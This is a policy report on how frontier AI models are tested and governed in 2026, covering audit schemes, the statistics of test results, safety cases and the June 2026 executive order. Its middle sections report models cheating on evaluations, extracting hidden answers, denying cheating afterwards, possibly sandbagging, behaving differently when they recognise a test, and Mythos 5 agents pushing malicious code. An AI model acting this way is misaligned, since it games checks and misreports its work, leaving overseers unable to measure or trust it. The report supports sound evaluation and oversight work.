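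Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government's export controls took it offline. That may have been too late for the testing to be included in the system card, which Anthropic published on 9 June. Developers can also leave out contributors by mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists a correction, made two days after publication, that added a missing credit for the Center for AI Safety's work on a virology test. The center, known as CAIS, is a non-profit unrelated to CAISI.

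CAISI's absence from several system cards in a row is some evidence that it found less than UK AISI. But companies write system cards about their own products, and no rule requires them to list every outside test. A public record of which body tested which model, and when, would show whether CAISI had tested these models without revealing any results.

Readers may learn little about what outside testers added, even from a card that credits them. In September, Anthropic reported that METR's testing of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was consistent with its own assessment. In the same card, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the summer's accidents in hacking tests. METR's agreement is reassuring, but Anthropic had learned more from those accidents than from a planned evaluation.

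A developer's assurance can also replace an outside test. When UK AISI couldn't check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, OpenAI said its external red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. The criticism is fair, although OpenAI's assurance is better evidence than no retest.

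### Uneven practice among developers

OpenAI and Anthropic publish unusually detailed system cards, so judging the industry by them would overstate the quality of its testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

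A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the weakness isn't due to unsolved science. The gap between combined best practice and the median company was largest in governance, at 75% versus 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, which banks and airlines have had for decades.

The policies were often vague. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, or would act "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured their risk against their competitors' risk, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

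These scores measure what companies promised in writing. A company may test more carefully than its policy requires or ignore the policy, and some policies have changed since December 2025. The vague wording matters more now that laws refer to these documents. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it's unclear what would count as a violation. An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise to pause, but it's much harder to check whether it kept a promise to consider pausing.

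### Who would do the testing under the new schemes

Several proposals would have more outsiders check developers' models. They differ in who would do the checking and whether a developer could refuse it.

| Scheme | Who checks | What binds the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| White House accord | An external auditor | A voluntary accord with six companies |
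| Illinois | Auditors, once a year | State law |
| California | Auditors on a state register | State law |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Private verifiers licensed by CAISI | Nothing yet |
| Research-centre proposal | Federally funded research centres | Nothing yet |

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could watch training and internal use, which tests timed to a release don't cover.

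People who work inside a company for years may start to share its views. Partly for this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors at nuclear power plants to other sites after some years. Those inspectors are also public employees with legal powers. An embedded evaluator whom the company can remove has much less protection, so the pledges will achieve little unless evaluators can report a serious problem to someone outside the company.

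The White House accord provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. However, an auditor could work without testing the model itself, by confirming only that the company ran every test in its policy, kept the records and told its board. Such an audit would show whether the company had skipped a test, but not whether the tests were any good.

Annual audits, as in Illinois, are also better for checking a company's procedures than its models. OpenAI released three major models in the last five months of 2025. An auditor who came once a year would have examined most of them months after their public release, if at all, but could still have checked whether the company followed the same procedure for each one.

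California's register deals with a different problem, which is that anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. Customers and officials can use it to see who offers audits, but a listing alone doesn't show that an auditor is competent. The state would need an entry test, or a way to remove bad auditors, before a listing meant much.

The draft Great American AI Act would go furthest by requiring every frontier developer to have an auditor licensed by CAISI. According to Transformer, developers wouldn't have to follow their auditors' recommendations. CAISI would mainly influence the auditors, who would lose their business without a licence.

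In October, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan Liu for the classified tests under the June 2026 order. Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for a dangerous model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. She would bring in federally funded research centres, which universities and non-profits run under government contracts, as MIT does with Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

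This arrangement suits classified work because developers wouldn't fund the assessment and CAISI wouldn't have to hire everyone itself. But it would add a step to a process in which the government has at most 30 days with a model. The centres also depend on government contracts, so they may hesitate to contradict the agencies that fund them.

### Should public testers check private ones?

Private evaluators can pay staff more and hire faster than the government, and several can test different models at the same time. If they did most of the routine testing, a public body could concentrate on classified topics and on checking the private evaluators' results.

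Such checks can require fairly few staff. Suppose two public testers spend two weeks re-running part of the private tests on each of ten models in six months. That takes 40 person-weeks, or four people at the 11 testing weeks per person assumed in the earlier staffing estimate. Testing every model in full would take 22 people. If an evaluator had done ten tests badly and the agency re-ran a random tenth of all that evaluator's tests, it would have about a 65% chance of rechecking at least one of the bad ones (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>).

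An agency could also license evaluators based on how many planted faults they find in a practice model, which would be better evidence of their skill than a list of qualifications.

The most serious objection to private testing is that the developer usually chooses and pays the tester. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment there in which auditors were instead assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to rechecks. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then polluted less.

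AI evaluators may be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, and developers do publish some unfavorable results. Still, part of Gujarat's remedy would be easy to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, and a public body could use it to pay evaluators and assign them to models. Assigning them at random would be harder, because only a few groups can properly test a frontier model's biology or hacking skills.

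The same small evaluation groups often work for competing developers. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another, and suggest precautions that auditors in other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and access only to the information each person needs.

Private testing also varies in quality. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 hacking runs and found three breaches of real organisations by its models, which it blamed on a misunderstanding with Irregular. UK AISI also had an accident that summer, so public ownership does not guarantee care. But UK AISI published a detailed incident report, and a licence could require private evaluators to do the same.

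NIST already supervises private testers of encryption products. Manufacturers pay accredited laboratories to test each product, and NIST and its Canadian partner check the results before issuing a certificate. Manufacturers have at times waited more than a year for this review, and a frontier model might be replaced twice in that time. A similar system for AI would have to allow most releases on the basis of private test results, with the government quickly rechecking a sample. It would require a full government test before release only for the most dangerous abilities.

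The last objection is that a public body that only supervises will forget how to test. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and the regulator's engineers didn't fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two fatal crashes. Four people who re-run other people's tests would be in a similar position within a few years. They would know the private evaluators' methods well, but might miss a danger that none of those methods measured, like the one UK AISI noticed with Astra.

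A public team therefore has to keep building some tests of its own and running them in full on a few important models each year. That needs more than four people, though probably fewer than 22. Testing models itself would also help the team hire, since good engineers are more likely to join a team that tests new models than one that only checks paperwork.

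## What a test result can and cannot show

Any tester, public or private, can run a good test and then conclude too much from it. When UK AISI reports that a model took over a simulated company network, the result is strong evidence that the model can attack a network like that one. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model could break into a bank or whether its developer should release it, which are usually the questions ministers and journalists want answered.

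### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

The table orders the claims a tester might make by how much evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How far public testers get |
|---|---|---|
| The model did this task once | One run, and a check of the log for cheating | They do this routinely |
| It does such tasks at a given rate | Many runs on many tasks that represent the wider group | They often give a rate for one fixed set of tasks |
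| It cannot do them | Repeated failure with the best available prompts, tools and budget, and evidence that the model was trying | They can rarely support this, and only under stated conditions |
| It helps a person cause harm | A comparison of people with and without the model on realistic tasks | They mostly test the model's knowledge instead |
| It is safe to release | Evidence on abilities, safeguards, monitoring and security, and a decision about how much risk to accept | They contribute evidence, and the developer decides |

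A later claim doesn't always include the earlier ones. A model might help a novice hacker a great deal without being able to finish an attack by itself.

Public testing usually stops at the second claim, and often supports only a narrow version of it, such as a success rate on The Last Ones alone. Red-teaming of safeguards provides useful evidence for the fifth claim, but a filter that withstands attacks is only one of the things that make a release safe.

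### Why failure shows less than success

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test. A failure may come from a lack of ability, but there are other possible explanations.

A test result may understate what a model can do, for instance because the testers set the token limit too low. The UK AI Security Institute found that this limit even affects how fast frontier models seem to be improving.

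The model may also be holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes how Anthropic's 2026 risk report treats this possibility. A person could instruct a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or the model could choose to, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. Most outside testers don't have fine-tuning access, but testers who do can train the model on a few good answers and see whether its score rises more than such brief training could plausibly explain.

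Even if the testers did everything well and the model tried its hardest, somebody may later write a better scaffold. An open-weight model's weights stay the same after release, but users can keep improving the software around it for years.

Statistics set another limit. Suppose a model fails in all 50 of its attempts at a task. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>50</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

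(1 − p)<sup>50</sup> = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/50</sup> ≈ 0.058

The model could therefore succeed almost 6% of the time and still have a one-in-twenty chance of producing this result. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same rate. If many people use the model, a 6% success rate could still mean many successes.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound | Successes that rate would produce in a million uses |
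|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The last column gives the highest number that the result does not rule out, and the true number could be zero. To show with the same confidence that a model would succeed at most once in a million uses, a tester would need about three million attempts without a success, which is not feasible when each run takes hours.

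The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 50 attempts were ten runs on each of five tasks, and every run on the same task ended the same way, they would give only as much information as five attempts. The upper bound would then be 45%.

The bound also holds only if real use resembles the test, with the same kind of task, model version, scaffold and budget. A million users would try a much greater variety of tasks, and some would be better than the testers at getting results out of the model. The filters on the public product would stop other users.

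### Checking that a success is genuine

Testers also have to check that a success didn't come from cheating, which is much more common on some tests than on others. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI report that models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of attempts on the centre's private test of exploiting known software flaws, compared with at least 0.3% on Cybench. One badly written scorer can affect the amount of cheating much more than the models' general tendency to cheat.

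UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model tried to cheat on some hacking tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the five models' rates ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%, with GPT-5.4 the highest at 67 of 475 runs. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more. UK AISI counts all attempts to cheat, so its figures are higher than if it counted only successful ones.

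When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The forbidden action often didn't appear in their written reasoning. UK AISI therefore has staff read the transcripts behind its published results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. Testers with only a week's access don't have time for this check.

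In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so often that the measurement was unreliable. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

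METR usually measures a time horizon, as UK AISI does, but for programming tasks and at a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Sol's measured time horizon depended on how METR scored the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
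|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's normal rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every 4.2 months, as UK AISI calculated for METR's tasks, that gap equals about 19 months of progress. The middle estimate, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work, so it is hardly a measurement. Leaving out the cheating had removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which determine the result for a strong model.

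One reason to count successes achieved by cheating is that a criminal wouldn't care whether a model followed the rules. But a trick that reveals the answers to METR's tests doesn't show that the model could complete a week-long project where no answers exist. Counting cheating as failure avoids that mistake but may understate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

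METR still reached a conclusion, using scores OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI progress. It judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of existing models in software and research, and couldn't fully automate AI research. That is a reasonable judgement, but the scores came from the developer, and the trend would be least useful if a model had made a sudden jump.

### Models that recognise a test

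Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. This is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of capability. A model that recognises a hacking exercise still has to solve it, so this won't raise its score, although it could prompt the model to hold back. But a tester who wants to know whether a model would sabotage its employer's work learns much less if the model behaved well because it suspected a test.

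In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, published by UK AISI, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company. Another model played the human users and simulated the output of the software tools. The assistants' tasks gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research, such as work on making a model less inclined to preserve itself.

The researchers first searched the transcripts for remarks about being in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%, respectively.

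They also showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test. Opus 4.5 was slightly better than the older Sonnet 4.5 at telling the sabotage tests from real use, even though it mentioned being tested about half as often. A tester who counted only spontaneous remarks could easily have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

More realistic simulations make tests harder for models to recognise, but only up to a point. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and gave the models ordinary programming tasks. The models could then hardly tell the simulation from UK AISI's real records. The best model was right 62% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. The sabotage tasks remained easier to recognise, which the researchers think may be unavoidable. Companies probably don't yet give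 models such sensitive work, so a model with that information can treat the task itself as evidence of a test.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. They describe this as initial evidence in Opus 4.5's favour, but warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident that nobody would catch it. Running the same test more times wouldn't rule that out.

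CAISI has written about cheating but doesn't appear to have published a measurement of evaluation awareness. Figures from elsewhere are hard to compare because each comes from a different test:

- *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's alignment tests.
- Anthropic reported significantly more remarks about being tested from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models.
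- Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it isn't confined to American models.

Experiments suggest that recognising a test can change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several in which researchers altered a model's internal state or written reasoning to make it more or less aware of a test. This changed the model's behaviour, though the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. In related work, researchers trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during tests but not in ordinary use. The model sometimes added them without mentioning a test, so searching its transcripts for such mentions would have missed those cases.

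The effect of evaluation awareness may also be small. Anthropic found signs of it in Claude Opus 4.8 but thought it had affected the model's behaviour only modestly.

This makes improvements in behaviour hard to interpret. After the July incident in which Mythos 5 agents tried to get malicious code into a real software project, both UK AISI and Anthropic found that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. METR raised the same difficulty about OpenAI's models. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to catch it. A successor that misbehaved much less might worry METR more, because training could have taught it to avoid detection.

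Evaluators are sometimes right to report no result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model had too often mentioned being tested.

Testers can try to remove the clues, but it isn't easy. Anthropic has started basing some scenarios on real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform and took steps to hide where the agent was running. The agent still identified the institute and one of the agent's human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

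### Simulated networks and defended ones

A hacking test can overstate or understate a model's ability if its conditions differ from those an attacker would face. The UK AI Security Institute says its test networks for Claude Mythos Preview had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

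A rough calculation shows how much a security team could reduce an attack's chance of success. The attack on The Last Ones has 32 steps. Suppose a model always completes it when nobody is watching, but defenders have a 5% chance at each step of noticing and stopping it. The model would then succeed 19% of the time (0.95<sup>32</sup>). Each company would be much safer, but an attacker who tried five similar companies would still have about a 66% chance of succeeding against at least one.

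Other test conditions make a model look more dangerous than the product most people can use, such as when UK AISI disables some of the model's safety filters.

The July attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can breach a real company, which no simulation could show. But one incident isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and because this one involved hundreds of agents, it can't show what a criminal with one account could do.

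### Whether a model helps a novice

Testing a model by itself can't show how much it helps a person. That takes an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants worked on their own for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

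The tasks represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Separate tasks covered handling and measuring liquids, and measuring RNA. Participants were given no protocol and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

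The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial couldn't show much about whether the models helped. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%.

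Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, so the tasks were much harder than they expected. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from a 6.6% success rate.

The other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The researchers combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

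The trial is also good evidence that a model's high scores on biology tests don't translate directly into success in the lab. The models were chosen for their strong benchmark results and had no safety filters, yet both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which a novice may not notice. Some skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination, are probably easier to learn from a video than from text.

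Novices who were better at using AI might have benefited more from it. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. But those who used the models more weren't more successful at growing cells, so extra use alone may not have helped.

The models used were out of date by the time the results came out on 18 February 2026. Participants mostly used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got access to GPT-5 only two weeks before the trial ended. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were all released before the results were published. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared since.

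The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it made some tasks easier than in reality. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst risk from frontier models.

A public agency could keep such evidence more current by running smaller trials on one or two difficult steps with each new generation of models. Those trials would be faster and produce more successes to compare, but they would show less about whether someone could complete the whole process.

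### Combining evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades, and the UK AI Security Institute began work on versions for AI in 2024. The writer starts with a precise claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A reader can then see which claim a test result supports and how an error in that result would affect the argument.

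A developer could offer two lines of argument to support a claim that releasing a model won't give novices much more help in making a biological weapon.

The first argument is that the model wouldn't help them much even without safeguards. Knowledge tests and uplift trials would be the main evidence. In November 2024, UK AISI published a template for a similar argument about hacking, which it calls an "inability" argument. Such arguments are simple, but they stop working once models become capable enough. A developer could hardly make one about hacking after a model had completed UK AISI's hardest network in every run.

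The second line accepts that the model could help and relies on protection. It needs three things to be true:

- The filters block nearly all harmful requests, and getting round them takes an expert many hours. A red team can test this.
- The company notices people who keep trying and closes their accounts. Its records can show this, and testers can check with accounts that behave suspiciously on purpose.
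- Nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the filters. This needs a security review, because questioning the model can't establish it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of those three claims has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 73% (0.9<sup>3</sup>). If the inability argument has an 80% chance of being right and is independent of the three claims, the chance that both arguments fail is about 5% (0.2 × 0.27).

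But the two lines of argument may not be independent. If the same testers had only five days with the model, they could have missed both a dangerous ability and a serious jailbreak. In the worst case, the second line fails whenever the inability argument does, and the risk is 20%. A reviewer should therefore look for assumptions that several parts of the argument share. Evaluation awareness is a particular problem in arguments about a model's own intentions, because it can undermine several behavioural tests at once. Business Standard reports that Anthropic intends to keep parallel lines of argument for this reason.

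Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview takes a similar approach and includes information that a list of test scores would mostly leave out. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was much more capable than its predecessors, worked more independently and sometimes took worrying steps to get round obstacles, but pointed to better monitoring and better alignment tests. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it thought were tolerable at that level of ability but would not be for more capable models.

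The main weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants to show the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case was full of errors and people had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. A developer could make the same mistake with a model that has caused no known harm. Public testers can reduce this danger by trying to disprove the most important claims instead of repeating tests whose results everyone expects.

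### Two wordings of the same finding

Suppose that a model fails all 50 attempts to take over a simulated network. An agency could report it like this:

> The model cannot hack company networks and is safe to release.

This turns a failure under particular conditions into a general inability, and then into a decision about release for which the test gives almost no evidence. A sound version would be longer:

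The final version of the model, with its filters off, failed in all 50 attempts to take over one simulated network, which had automatic defences but no security staff. Each attempt used a standard scaffold and up to 100 million tokens. If the attempts were independent, the model's success rate under these conditions is probably below 6%. Testers read every log and found no sign of refusal or a broken environment. They also found no sign that the model had deliberately underperformed, but they cannot rule it out. They did not test other networks, larger budgets or a human expert working with the model.

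A press officer will probably want to cut most of that. If only one sentence can stay, the first is the best choice, because it reports what happened without claiming that the model is incapable of the attack.

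## Publishing results and acting on them

The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market, but CAISI and UK AISI can only pass on their findings. In the summer of 2026, the US government intervened in the release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on either decision. That June, administration officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

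### Where a finding can go

Testers usually tell the developer first, because it can act fastest. OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. But engineers can't resolve a high score on a hacking test that quickly. The developer can add safeguards, limit who gets the model or delay the release, and each option costs it money or customers.

Testers can also share their findings with other agencies. If a model can break into a common type of hospital system, the cyber-defence agency CISA can warn hospitals before the model is released. If the model has found an unknown flaw in a widely used program, the program's makers need time to write a patch before the flaw becomes public. The June 2026 order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that checks such flaws and coordinates the patches.

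Published results reach everyone else, including customers choosing between models, researchers who can check the method, and foreign governments. Publication matters most for open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. But criminals can also read the report and learn which model is best at hacking.

An official can also decide to restrict the model because of a finding. In the United States and Britain, that official works outside the testing body.

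| | Main public testers | Who can restrict a model | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI, with the NSA for the classified cyber benchmark | The Commerce Department, by restricting foreign access | Export control law |
| United Kingdom | UK AISI | Nobody, under any law written for frontier models | Regulators can enforce existing laws, such as those on online safety and personal data |
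| European Union | The AI Office | The European Commission, which can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The AI Act |

Congress has passed no law that lets an agency approve or block a frontier model's release to Americans. Export controls come closest to giving an agency that power. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so a company that can't tell its foreign users from its American ones may have to cut off both.

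### The June 2026 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns defending government and private computer systems. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

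The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies set a threshold, and the NSA director decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

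For a developer that takes part, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as covered.
2. The agencies assess the model, and the NSA director decides.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
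5. The developer releases the model more widely, on a date that the order leaves open.

As worded, the government's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and public release may come later. Press accounts, including Breaking Defense (2026), often count the 30 days back from public release instead. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the terms. An unsigned draft had asked for 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

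The order doesn't specify what happens if the government finds something alarming. It gives no agency the power to delay a model's release and sets no penalty for developers that don't take part. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The executive order does not mention CAISI. It requires the lead agencies to consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, who must act through the director of NIST. That mention of NIST was not in the initial draft, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that, as a result, an intelligence agency makes the final determination rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

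Another law firm's note, Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU AI Act's public criteria. A developer can calculate before training whether its model will exceed the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but not how the model will score on a secret hacking test. One advantage of the American approach is that it can catch a dangerous model that needed little computation to train.

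Any threshold based on test results will misclassify some models. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is designated as covered if it takes over a test network in at least half of ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 40% would be designated 37% of the time, and a model with a rate of 60% would be missed 17% of the time. With 40 runs, these errors fall to about 13% and 7%. A developer can't sensibly dispute a borderline designation unless it knows how many runs the agencies made.

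### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The government intervened in two releases before the benchmark and the framework were due. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". This included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*, and cut off every customer to be sure of doing so.

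ChinaTalk reports that the directive was an "is-informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls. The bureau uses these letters to tell one company that a particular export needs a licence, without first writing a general rule. This is quick, but the public gets no chance to comment, and other companies can't tell what would lead the bureau to send them the same letter.

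The reported reason was a jailbreak. RUSI describes a disagreement over a suspected flaw that adversaries might exploit, and ChinaTalk adds that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently helped to prompt the letter. A jailbreak alone is a weak reason, since UK AISI's experts have bypassed the safeguards of every system they have reported on. Officials needed to know how much skill this one took and how much more the jailbroken model could help an attacker than competing models could. They have not published those measurements, if they had them.

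CAISI could have supplied them. Transformer reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's abilities and that his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline, but that their work had little effect on the outcome. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access.

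Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of partners. It had told the government which partners were taking part. The company said it had shown officials the model in advance and was limiting the launch at their request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes all three statements. According to Transformer, CAISI again played only a peripheral part in the decision.

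The 12 days gave selected organisations a head start on attackers, which was the aim of the June order. But nobody outside the government can tell whether a test result set the length of the delay or ended it.

### The framework that nobody has published

The White House said it had finished the framework by the August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen them, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Officials briefed a handful of companies and told them the text would stay private. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing won't volunteer for a review they know so little about. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) points out that open-source developers were largely left out.

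Some details have leaked. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), a partisan outlet's summary of an Axios report, gives these:

- The reviews cover closed models with advanced capabilities and exempt open-source ones.
- The models stay in secure environments during the review, with access for several administration officials.
- The developer's own employees have limited use of the model for the 30 days.

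The limit on employees would be the biggest departure from the published order, which has no provision on internal use. It could prevent accidents like the July attack on Hugging Face, at least for a month. The exemption for open-source models is harder to defend on safety grounds, though the best of them have so far been some months behind the closed ones.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four agencies in early September to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked for the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the reviews. On 30 October, the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which run to 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*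 (2026).

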